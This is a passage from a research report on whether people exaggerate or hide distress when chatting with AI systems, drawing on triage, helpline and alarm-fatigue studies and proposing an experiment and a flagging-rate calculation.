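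Another user moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal. A third came to see the refusal as a machine's safety measure, but still felt that nobody could help. Tang and colleagues don't describe anyone reacting by making their problem sound worse, but six interviews are too few to show that this is rare.

Chat logs would be better evidence, because people may not remember how they reworded a message. A researcher could find conversations in which someone raised the same complaint twice, then rate whether the second version was more intense, more explicit or about something more severe. But the logs wouldn't include a private measure of how the user felt, so the researcher couldn't tell overstatement from real frustration with the first answer.

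### Reasons to sound calmer

Chatbots may teach people to hide their distress rather than overstate it. Someone who wants to keep talking has good reason to avoid words that could lead the chatbot to give a helpline script, end the conversation or alert another person.

Therapists already see clients adjust what they disclose to avoid an unwanted response. One professional told Tang and colleagues that after she has had to act on clients' suicidal intent, they often feel betrayed and decide to tell her nothing more, because they don't want her to call the police again. Another warns all her patients in advance that she must take steps if she thinks they will kill themselves, so they know the rule before they decide what to say. A therapist can try to rebuild trust over later sessions, but the first professional doubted that an AI could do the same.

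Users had similar fears. One worried that a call to 988, the US crisis line, could send police to someone who didn't need them. Another was chatting about how alcohol affected him more as he aged when the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. If advice to see a doctor can cause this distrust, a reply that treats an unhappy person as an emergency could well do the same.

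Such fears are common among the people who have most to disclose. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Asked why they had turned to AI rather than to a person, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 53.0% feared judgement or misunderstanding, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant said nobody would be available to watch their husband, who had Alzheimer's, if they went into hospital. A chatbot that alerts other people does what many of these users were trying to avoid.

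Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts, three that offered resources or a handover to a person and three that continued the conversation. The researchers turned each ranking into a score from −3 (all the conversational replies first) to +3 (all the resources and handovers first). The average was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with some, and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. On average, then, the people at highest risk had almost no preference between the two kinds of reply.

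A referral may also do little for a person in crisis. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep. Another sought help with her own condition without expressing any distress, asking how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman has undiagnosed bipolar". She may have been concealing her distress or just using the chatbot like a search engine.

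Other findings are evidence against concealment from chatbots. Varadarajan and colleagues measured people's fear of telling a professional, which was one of the reasons they chose a chatbot, so they may be more open there than anywhere else. Among the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 44% used the chatbot to vent, and some said they had "really opened up". Tang and colleagues interviewed one user who found it easier to be honest with a chatbot because he didn't have to consider what someone else would think of him.

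People do not always object to referrals. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89.1% had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support, and 97.9% of those endorsed the practice. The 97.9% probably includes people who thought it depended on the situation, because in the same paper 72% to 87% endorsed this and similar behaviours outright. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. Their survey participants also rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. They rated the long-term effects higher (4.07) than the short-term ones (3.49). But the short-term effect probably matters more for learning, because the user feels it before typing the next message.

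None of these three studies compared what users felt with what they typed. They also probably missed people who tried a chatbot once, disliked the response and never went back. In Ajmani and colleagues' sample, 79.2% were satisfied with the conversation they described. There is therefore good evidence that users have a motive to conceal what they feel, but not yet that they do so.

### Replies that reward escalation and replies that punish it

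Whether users escalate or hold back should depend on what changes when they sound more distressed.

| What a more intense message brings | What the user is likely to learn |
|---|---|
| A longer, warmer reply that asks what has happened | Sound worse |
| Advice fitted to the user's situation | Sound worse, unless a plain account brings the same advice |
| A full reply with a helpline number added | Little, if the user can ignore the number |
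| A helpline script instead of a reply | Sound calmer, or leave |
| The end of the conversation | Sound calmer, or leave |
| A message to a friend, or a call to the police | Sound calmer, unless the user wanted someone to step in |

Whether a reply acts as a reward or a punishment can depend on the person receiving it. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants for rankings, 21.8% put an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% put it last.

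A chatbot can also respond more warmly as messages become more intense, then switch to a script above a certain intensity. Suppose the ten users from the earlier model, whose needs run from 1 to 10, get a caring reply worth 6 to them if they write at intensity 7 or 8. At 9 or 10, they get only a helpline script, which is worth nothing to them. Each point by which they exaggerate or play down their distress reduces their net benefit by 2.

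Users 4, 5 and 6 still exaggerate and write 7, but users 9 and 10 now write 8, because losing 2 or 4 is better than losing a reply worth 6. Everyone with a need of 4 or more writes either 7 or 8, and the two users with the greatest need report the same intensity as the user with a need of 8. Half of the ten users misreport, yet the average intensity rises only from 5.5 to 5.8, so a developer that tracked the average would hardly notice the change.

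If real chatbots work like this, overstatement and concealment could both occur. People who are unhappy but not in danger would exaggerate to get more warmth, while people in danger would tone down their messages to keep it. Concealment would be more dangerous because it would hide people from the crisis protocols meant to find them.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could test this by varying how a chatbot responds to intensity while measuring users' feelings separately. Adults with everyday worries and no recent suicidal thoughts would talk to a chatbot three times a week for six weeks. Before each chat, they would rate their distress on a form the chatbot couldn't read. Everyone would use the same version in the first week, to show how strongly each person normally words a given level of distress.

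For the next four weeks, the researchers would randomly give each participant one of four versions:

- **Even:** it answers mild and intense messages with equal warmth.
- **Rewarding:** it answers intense messages at greater length and more warmly.
- **Punishing:** it answers intense messages with a short list of support services.
- **Random:** it gives warm replies as often as the rewarding version does, but regardless of the wording.

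The random version matters because warm replies might make people more talkative or improve their mood, even if people don't learn which words bring those replies. All four versions would respond the same way to the facts of a problem. To check this beforehand, the researchers could adapt the method of Nepal and colleagues, who had clinicians write five opening messages at each of three levels of severity. The clinicians would instead write pairs of messages that disclose the same facts, one in mild language and one in intense language.

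Raters who didn't know which version a participant had used would score each message separately for intensity, explicitness and severity. Overstatement would be any intensity beyond what the participant's private rating and first-week messages predicted. Once a week, participants would also tell the chatbot about the same imaginary setback, such as a rejected job application. This would keep the source of distress constant, much as pain researchers can keep a painful stimulus constant.

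| Explanation | Private distress | Intensity of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Learned overstatement | Similar in the rewarding and random groups | Higher in the rewarding group |
| Real worsening after cold replies | Rises in the groups that get cold replies | Rises with private distress |
| Concealment | Similar in the punishing and even groups, or higher in the punishing group | Lower in the punishing group |
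| No learning | Similar in all groups | Similar in all groups |

To separate deliberate exaggeration from habit, the researchers could explain the rule to half of each group, much as Cen and colleagues told participants what their algorithm counted. If only the informed half exaggerated, the exaggeration would probably be deliberate. If the others also exaggerated but couldn't describe the rule in a confidential interview, habit would be more likely. In a final week, everyone would move to the even version and learn that wording no longer mattered. Exaggeration should then stop quickly if it was deliberate and fade more slowly if it was a habit. Participants could also write to a volunteer listener at the end, to test whether they used their new tone with a person. The even group would provide the neutral comparison missing from Bernays and colleagues' email results.

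The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. If it were as large as the pooled effect of rewards on reported pain (0.80 standard deviations), about 25 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Goergen and colleagues found a difference of only 0.26 between AI and human assessment in the study with the no-assessment group. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 230 people per group, and comparing the informed and uninformed halves would take more.

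The researchers would have to measure dropout as a separate outcome, because if the punishing version drove away its most distressed users, those who stayed would seem to have learned to sound calmer. The experiment would probably also underestimate how much people conceal in a crisis, because a list of support services is much less frightening than a visit from the police.

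## What medical triage shows about overstated and understated need

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on a chatbot, but hospitals and medical helplines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They can't see everyone at once, so they have to decide who goes first, based partly on what patients tell them.

In triage, a nurse, a call handler or an online form collects information, and patients are sorted by urgency into categories or sent to a particular service. *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK* (Park, Lee and Wallace, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, and in 19 of them staff did at least some of the triage by telephone. Emergency department staff can also check signs that patients can't easily control, such as heart rate and temperature, but staff on the phone have only the patient's words and tone of voice. Someone reading an online form has only the words, as a chatbot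 does.

### Patients who learn the categories

Under the South African Triage Scale, a nurse first looks for problems, such as chest pain or altered consciousness, that put a patient in an urgent category. The nurse then calculates a score from the patient's vital signs, which can make the category more urgent. Orange patients should see a doctor within 10 minutes, yellow patients within an hour and green (non-urgent) patients within four hours. In practice, green patients at some hospitals wait 16 hours or more.

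*Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* (Pather, Mash and van Hoving, 2025) is based on 2022 interviews with 20 lead clinicians from 15 hospitals and health centres. The clinicians described patients who had learned that complaining of collapse, chest pain, palpitations or shortness of breath would get them into the yellow or orange triage category. One recalled patients who arrived slumped in a wheelchair, then got up and moved to a chair as soon as the nurse had triaged them. Doctors often noticed that the complaint didn't fit the category but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue, which gave the patient a reason to exaggerate again.

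Most of these patients overstated their problem by claiming a symptom they didn't have. Only those in wheelchairs did something comparable to a chatbot user writing "I can't take another second of this" about an ordinary bad week.

The interviews don't show how common any of this is. The researchers spoke to clinicians rather than patients, and a doctor who finds nothing wrong can't easily tell invented chest pain from real pain with a harmless cause. Staff at one centre believed that 60% of their yellow patients should have been green, but nurses contributed to this as well as patients. They sometimes upgraded relatives and people they knew, or patients who were getting upset or had waited a very long time. Upgrading people for being upset rewards visible distress, as chatbots may also do.

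Patients also need some idea of the triage rule before they can exploit it. Adeniji and Mash (2016) interviewed nine patients in Cape Town for *Patients' perceptions of the triage system in a primary healthcare facility*, and most of them knew nothing about triage. Some thought the nurses favoured people they knew. One woman in the green category had learned to hide her distress, saying that "you have to be careful not to express your own emotions" if you want the staff to help.

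### A button for jumping the queue

In *Giving callers the option to bypass the telephone waiting line* (2019), Danish researchers Ebert, Huibers and colleagues let callers to two out-of-hours medical helplines press 9 to go to the front of the queue if they thought their condition was severe enough. Callers faced no penalty for pressing it without good reason. If they cared only about their own waiting time, nearly all of them would have pressed it, but only 2,905 of 97,791 (3%) did.

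Part of the explanation is that most callers had little to gain, since the median wait was under two minutes. The Copenhagen helpline told callers the expected wait, and the odds of pressing 9 were 6.6 times as high when it was at least 15 minutes as when it was two minutes or less. Callers at busy times may have had different problems, but more people probably claim urgency when it saves them more time.

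Callers who jumped the queue also tended to be sicker. In a second 2019 paper by Ebert, Huibers and colleagues, on whether callers misuse this option, staff answered a short questionnaire after each call. They rated 18.5% of the adults who had pressed 9 to jump the queue as having a severe, potentially life-threatening problem, compared with about 5% of other adults. They considered 23% of all uses "not relevant" given the caller's whole situation, and about 37% on strictly medical grounds. Even if everyone in that 37% had exaggerated, they would have made up only about 1% of all callers. The true figure is probably lower, because a frightened caller can sincerely believe a problem is more urgent than it is. However, about 38% of callers declined to take part, and they might have behaved differently.

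People seem more willing to overstate urgency when the alternative is much worse than a few minutes on hold. Gage, Herron and colleagues (2026), in *English general practice in a period of change*, quote a patient who faced a wait of weeks for an ordinary appointment and so booked urgent ones instead, "which makes me feel guilty". Guilt was one of the deterrents that could keep people honest in the ten-user model, but it didn't stop this patient.

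Online consultation forms can similarly tempt patients to exaggerate. For *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners and 21 patients in and around Bristol. Some practitioners said that patients exaggerated to be seen sooner, and some patients said they chose their words for the same reason. One said she had to "bend" the form to make it work, and had found that "I'm having a hard time" seemed to get her an appointment. That phrase is not extreme, and it may well have been true. Like the user who first wrote "a bit low", she may have needed only slightly stronger wording.

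### Why over-triage isn't a measure of exaggeration

Over-triage means treating a case as more urgent than it is, and it is common. In 22 of the 26 call categories in *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments*, a study of emergency calls in Finland, at least half of the calls that dispatchers rated as urgent turned out not to be.

Dispatchers could send many unneeded ambulances even if every caller gave an accurate account. They accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse than sending an ambulance to someone with indigestion. *The potential of new prediction models for emergency medical dispatch prioritisation* gives this as the reason dispatchers substantially over-triage chest pain, which is usually harmless. Dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* said that following their protocol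 exactly meant sending ambulances they didn't think anyone needed.

Agitation may still get some callers a faster response. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* attributes 38% of over-triage at one centre to calls that dispatchers labelled "undefined problem". Dispatchers could use this label when a caller was too agitated to give useful answers, but also when the caller wasn't near the patient or the dispatcher hadn't asked the right questions. Nobody separated these cases, so the effect of agitation could be large or tiny.

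Pain scores seem easier to exploit, because patients rate their own pain from 0 to 10. *The Effect of Pain on the Relationship Between Triage Acuity* (Lin, Ku and colleagues, 2025) analysed 132,308 adult visits to US emergency departments. Hospitals would be expected to admit a larger share of patients from triage level 1, the most urgent, than from level 2.

| Pain reported at triage | Admitted from level 1 | Admitted from level 2 |
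|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 45.1% | 36.1% |
| Mild (1–3) | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Moderate (4–6) | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| Severe (7–10) | 28.8% | 27.9% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mild and moderate pain leads to over-triage. Exaggeration is an unlikely cause, since someone trying to jump the queue would probably report a pain score higher than 3. The common diagnoses among level 1 patients with mild pain included cuts to the head or hand and unexplained chest pain, so the nurses were probably being careful. Exaggeration could be more common among patients who reported severe pain, whose admission rates also hardly differed between the two levels. But many people in severe pain don't need a hospital bed, so admission rates can't show whether these patients exaggerated.

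Lin and colleagues also describe a study by Davis and others, who recalculated Canadian triage categories as if no patient had reported any pain. The new categories were just as good at predicting who would need a hospital bed or intensive care, or would die within 72 hours. This suggests that a triage system can ignore how much pain people report and still find those in danger. However, it would also ignore patients' suffering, and people who turn to a chatbot for comfort mostly want it to respond to their suffering.

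### When patients and nurses disagree

Emergency patients often think their case is more urgent than the triage nurse does. Toloo, Aitken and colleagues compared the two views at eight public hospitals in Queensland (*Agreement between triage category and patient's perception of priority in emergency departments*, 2016). About 48% of patients expected a higher priority than the nurse had given them, 31% the same and 20% a lower one. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.07 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

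The 48% figure does not show that this many patients exaggerate. They gave their opinions to interviewers rather than to the nurse who decided their place in the queue, so they had little reason to inflate them. Those who expected a higher priority also reported more pain. They may have sincerely disagreed with the nurse because they felt worse, knew less about which symptoms are dangerous, or noticed something that the nurse missed.

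People's stated worry gives some information about how ill they are. In *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage*, Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) asked 11,338 callers to the Copenhagen helpline to rate their worry from 1 to 5 before they spoke to anyone. Of those who chose 5, 11.3% were in hospital within 48 hours, compared with about 5% of all callers. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and the reason for calling, the odds of admission were about three times as high for callers who chose 5 as for those who chose 1.

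A system that ignored strong expressions of worry would therefore lose useful information. But the adjusted odds were practically the same at 4 and 5, so the strongest claim added almost no information beyond the next strongest. Kartik's model predicts this pattern when people exaggerate and run out of stronger things to say, though callers may also find it hard to distinguish between being very worried and extremely worried.

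In *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2019), the same team tested whether seeing a caller's worry rating changes what call handlers do. The rating appeared on the handler's screen for a random half of 11,413 calls. Of those callers, 53.6% got a face-to-face consultation, compared with 52.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

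This trial is a cleaner test of the response link than most of the chatbot audits, because the two groups differed only in whether the handler could see a rating of the caller's worry. Many handlers overlooked the rating on a crowded screen, some didn't trust it, and others said they could already hear the worry in people's voices. The trial therefore shows that adding the rating made little difference, but tone of voice may still have mattered. In *Video triage in calls concerning children with fever*, parents whose calls were switched to video reported more worry beforehand than parents who stayed on the phone (a median of 4 against 3). Their children also tended to have more serious illnesses, which could explain the difference.

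### Having to be bad enough

People describe thresholds for mental health care so high that exaggerating might not be the only way patients meet them. Hospital staff interviewed for *Liaison psychiatry practitioners' views on accessing aftercare and psychological therapies* said that specialist services mostly took people with severe, lasting illness. One said that a patient had to be in "a psychiatric crisis, not a social crisis".

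Some patients come to feel that they need to get worse to receive care. *It All Exists Within Me* reports interviews with adults who had both an eating disorder and emotionally unstable personality disorder (also called borderline personality disorder, the condition Linehan's theory tries to explain). More than half had received a diagnosis or care only after going to hospital. One said that not being ill enough for care "motivates you to want to get worse so you'll get help". Practitioners quoted in *Mental health practitioners' experiences and practices in making decisions about onward care* had also seen patients who felt compelled to escalate self-harm to reach services.

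These patients aren't overstating their need, because becoming more ill or hurting themselves makes it more severe. This can happen even if a service ignores tone and responds only to the facts. People probably value a chatbot's reply far less than months of treatment, so the same pressure should be weaker, but developers shouldn't assume that a rule based on severity is harmless just because it doesn't reward strong language.

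Other people stop asking for help. A young woman quoted in *Young adults' perceptions of using wearables, social media and other technologies* saw no point in telling a doctor she was in crisis, because she would only be put on a six-month waiting list. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation* suggests that practitioners who have no service to offer may unknowingly play down what a patient tells them to justify giving no further care. A patient treated this way could conclude either that they need to say it more strongly or that nobody will believe them. We can't learn from interviews how many people react in each way.

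### How heart transplant rules changed treatment

Heart transplant data show how people respond when a priority rule changes. Before October 2018, the US system had three broad urgency levels, with most candidates in the top one. The new rules ranked patients more finely, based partly on the devices keeping them alive. According to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, patients on two temporary devices gained priority. These were the balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart, and ECMO, which does the work of the heart and lungs. Stable patients who could go home with a longer-term implanted pump lost priority.

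Doctors then used the temporary devices much more. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* reports that the use of balloon pumps to support patients until a transplant rose by more than 300%, even though patients had to meet strict blood flow and pressure criteria to qualify. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* reports that the share of transplant patients on ECMO rose from 1.4% to 5.8%.

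Some of this increase would have happened even if doctors had not changed their treatments, because the new rules moved patients with these devices up the list, so they would receive a larger share of the hearts. But there is also evidence that treatment changed. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* covers patients with rarer heart conditions. Most were at tier 4 when they joined the list and tended to be at tier 2 by the time of their transplant, and balloon pumps seem to explain the move. The patients' demographics at listing had hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a different group of people was joining the list.

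The doctors may have done nothing wrong. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* suggests that the policy favoured sicker patients, as intended, and that better technology kept more of them well enough for a transplant. Among urgent patients who weren't on ECMO, fewer died or deteriorated while waiting, and three-year survival after the transplant was similar.

In this case clinicians, not patients, escalated, and they changed the treatment rather than how they described it. Using a balloon pump is a far more serious step than typing "I'm desperate", but a donor heart is also worth far more than a kind reply, so we can infer little from the size of the change about how chatbot users would behave. The case does show that a clear threshold can quickly change behaviour even when the evidence of need is medical procedures and measurements.

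### People who ask for too little

Patients also understate their problems, which can be more dangerous because they may get no care at all. Valasaki, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *How do primary care consultation dynamics affect the timeliness of cancer diagnosis*, interviewed 75 patients with long-term conditions and 28 doctors and nurses in England. Patients often did their own triage before contacting anyone, asking themselves whether a symptom was "legitimate" enough. One patient with Parkinson's disease worried about "making a bit of a fuss" over something that might only be the Parkinson's.

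Those who do make an appointment may describe a serious symptom too mildly. One GP told Valasaki and colleagues that a patient might mention a warning sign of cancer in a way that didn't make it sound like one, so the doctor wouldn't think to investigate. Clinicians also sometimes blamed the physical symptoms of people with anxiety or depression on their mental health, and sounding more distressed might have made that more likely.

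Calm, clear speech can count against people too. In *Qualitative investigation of relatives' and service users' experience of mental healthcare*, some people with bipolar disorder felt that services didn't consider them ill enough, even though they had explained their risk of suicidal behaviour well. One recalled being told, "You are not depressed, you are bathed and clothed." In this report's terms, their messages were high in explicitness and severity but low in intensity, and staff seem to have responded to the low intensity. After repeated refusals, some felt they had to "scream for help".

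Expressing distress strongly doesn't guarantee a response. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* draws on 54 calls about children who later spent at least 24 hours in hospital. Parents with a foreign accent often rated their worry as high, yet call handlers often ignored or interrupted them. A chatbot could similarly misjudge people who write in a second language or describe distress in unfamiliar terms.

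Toloo and colleagues found that one patient in five expected a lower priority than the nurse gave them. Hospital staff examined those patients, but similar understatement may go unnoticed on an online form. Practitioners told Archer and colleagues that they could underestimate the risk when patients wrote too little, and some patients wrote little because they didn't know who would read what they wrote.

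### Safeguards that a chatbot could copy

Vital signs are the safeguard least affected by how people present themselves. A patient can falsely claim to have collapsed, but would struggle to fake a high temperature. But Pather and colleagues' interviewees blamed some mistakes on nurses who relied too heavily on vital signs, and they told many stories of green patients who had died in the waiting area or after going home. Vital signs also reveal little about loneliness or despair. A text chatbot has no equivalent, since it can't check a user's claim to have a racing heart.

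Triage's structured questions are much easier for a chatbot to copy. When someone writes "everything is falling apart", the chatbot can ask how they are sleeping and eating, whether they are getting to work, and whether they have thought about suicide. Someone who writes "a bit low" would get the same questions, so the answers would matter more than the opening words. But this works only if the chatbot asks the questions. In *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, four symptom checkers asked only 36.9% of the relevant questions about warning signs in a set of written cases, while four doctors asked 71.8%.

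Structured questions can also replace one kind of exaggeration with another. The Western Cape patients who claimed chest pain were exploiting a list of serious symptoms. A chatbot that gave its best replies to people who reported not sleeping would give others a reason to say the same. People may be more reluctant to exaggerate in such specific terms, though, because "I haven't slept for three days" is a plain lie if it's false, while "I can't cope" is a matter of opinion.

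Routine screening means asking everyone the same question, whether or not they seem to be in trouble, but staff often don't ask. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues cite a study of 200 helpline calls in which staff invited fewer than 2% of callers to say how they felt. They also cite a small trial of the worry scale, in which 180 callers volunteered more medically relevant information when asked about their worry. A chatbot could easily ask a similar question, although asking it in every conversation about emails or recipes would soon irritate users. Asking whenever someone mentions a personal difficulty, however mildly, would make more sense.

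Hospitals are also supposed to reassess people who have waited a long time, in case they have got worse or the first judgement was wrong. Guidelines in the Western Cape call for this after four hours, but staff almost never do it because they don't have time. A chatbot has time to ask again later in the conversation how things are going. If it has access to earlier chats, it can also notice that someone who always says they are "fine" has stopped mentioning friends. But it can't check on someone who has closed the window, perhaps because its first reply was brusque.

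The evidence that these safeguards are feasible is stronger than the evidence that they reduce exaggeration. None of the studies here compared how often patients overstated their problems with and without the safeguards. Text also makes triage harder for human clinicians. Park and colleagues describe a trial of web chat triage in which a nurse and a GP made the same recommendation in only 45% of 25 cases. When they differed, the nurse on the chat usually recommended more urgent care than the GP. This is a sensible way to deal with missing information, but it produces more false alarms for staff to handle.

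## Alarm fatigue and the discounting of repeated signals

People who keep getting false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alarm, or ignore it, even when it's real. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. If many chatbot users overstated their distress, the people and software that receive their messages might also start to give strong language less weight. A user who described their distress accurately would then get less help.

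### How often hospital monitors are wrong

Intensive care monitors track a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and raise an alarm when something looks dangerous. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 461 adults in five units at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or about one every eight minutes for each bed.

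Nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. The positive predictive value, or share of alarms that were real, was therefore about 11%. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the recording channels, produced 45% of the alarms checked. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

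Activities as trivial as brushing teeth set off some false alarms, and many true alarms needed no treatment. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device kept correcting it. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so a nurse who ignored these alarms would usually be right but would sometimes let a patient die.

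### Slower responses after alarms that needed no action

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm non-actionable if it was wrong or didn't call for treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87% of clinical alarms were non-actionable, and on the general ward, 99% were.

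The researchers then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room.

| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
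| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Perhaps the ward nurses still answered some alarms promptly and left the ones they distrusted for later.

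The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. Delays could also cause false alarms, rather than the reverse, because a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until a nurse has time to fix it.

The same hospital later filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours and analysed several possible causes of delay together, according to a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. HealthDay reports that nurses responded faster if they had less than a year's experience or were caring for only one patient, and slightly more slowly with each hour of their shift. About 0.5% of the alarms were actionable, and the delays didn't endanger any of the 100 patients. Bonafide concluded that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. Still, he and his colleagues warn in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) that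 a late response could be catastrophic if a patient's heart is about to stop.

### Sensory overload and rational discounting

Nurses might respond slowly because of sensory overload, where constant noise wears them out and they stop noticing alarms, true or false. Or they might be rationally discounting a particular alarm because they have learned it is usually false and decided to spend their time on something else. Fewer alarms of any kind would help with overload, while discounting should ease if a larger share of the alarms were true. Noise can't wear out a chatbot, but its developer can train it to discount strong language. The people who review flagged conversations could become overloaded and also learn to discount.

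Laboratory work shows that people tend to answer alarms less often when the alarms are less reliable. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

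Matching, which means checking alarms at the rate they turn out to be real, is a form of discounting, but it isn't fully rational. Suppose 25% of alarms are real, and a student loses 1 point for checking an alarm and 10 for missing a real one. Ignoring an alarm then loses the student 2.5 points on average, so the student should check them all. If missing a real one loses only 2 points, ignoring an alarm loses 0.5 on average, and the student should check none. Checking a quarter of them is never the best policy unless the student can tell which ones are likely to be real. Without such clues, a student who checks a quarter of the alarms misses three-quarters of the real ones on average.

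The students also saw and heard alarms of low, medium and high urgency. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, reports that urgency changed their response rates only modestly. If people treat messages the same way, someone whose audience has stopped trusting strong language may gain little by making it stronger.

Hospital evidence also mostly points to discounting. Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015), in *Alarm system management*, reviewed the research and found that how people respond to alarms depends most consistently on informativeness, roughly the share of alarms that correctly convey a specific hazard. This share ranged from 1% to 20% across health care. They found no good evidence that the total number of alarms directly affects responses.

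An experiment with magpies distinguishes between the two explanations. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played the birds eight alarm calls, either with or without a snake present. Without the snake, the birds spent 59% of their time on the lookout after the first call and 9% after the last. With the snake, the share went from 72% to 56%, which was not a significant drop. Since every bird heard the same number of calls, repetition alone can't explain why the response fell so far when there was no snake.

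In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations using the on-screen reminders and drug warnings that 112 primary care clinicians received in and around New York. Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient, with acceptance falling by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. This fits discounting, because a repeat rarely contains anything new.

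Acceptance also fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, which could reflect overload. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a contrary result, in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

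A low response rate can also mean that staff are choosing carefully. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten babies in a Dutch intensive care unit. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. Yet nurses in the unit said they could handle the number of alarms and considered most critical ones relevant. They were more likely to respond to longer alarms, and they responded faster to unstable babies. Many alarms stopped before a nurse could have reached the room, since half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within about ten seconds.

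Overload may also lead people to ignore alarms. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed information overload and time pressure, among other things. But people can evidently ignore alarms without being tired of them. One participant described alerts so poor that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

Much of the research can't separate the explanations because it measures how tired of alarms people say they are. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. The review counted 27 ways of measuring it, 16 of them questionnaires, and only two studies with laboratory designs. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days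 a month didn't report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked less. This is slight evidence against the overload explanation, though a survey this small could easily miss a modest difference.

### A million users and one flag

A system for detecting suicidal users has the same problem as a heart monitor, because what it detects is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the system flags 90% of them and mistakenly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are illustrative, not OpenAI's.

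The system would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so only 12% of the 11,335 flags would be correct. This is close to the 11% for the heart alarms in San Francisco. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes the same problem in systems that warn of rare hazards such as aircraft conflicts. The rarer the hazard, the more false alarms a designer must accept to avoid missing it.

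Now suppose overstatement doubles the false-positive rate to 2%. If the developer then raised the threshold to bring the rate back to 1%, the system might flag only 70% of the people with explicit signs, as the final column shows.

| | At first | After overstatement | After a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 19,970 | 9,985 |
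| Share of flags that are real | 12% | 6% | 10% |
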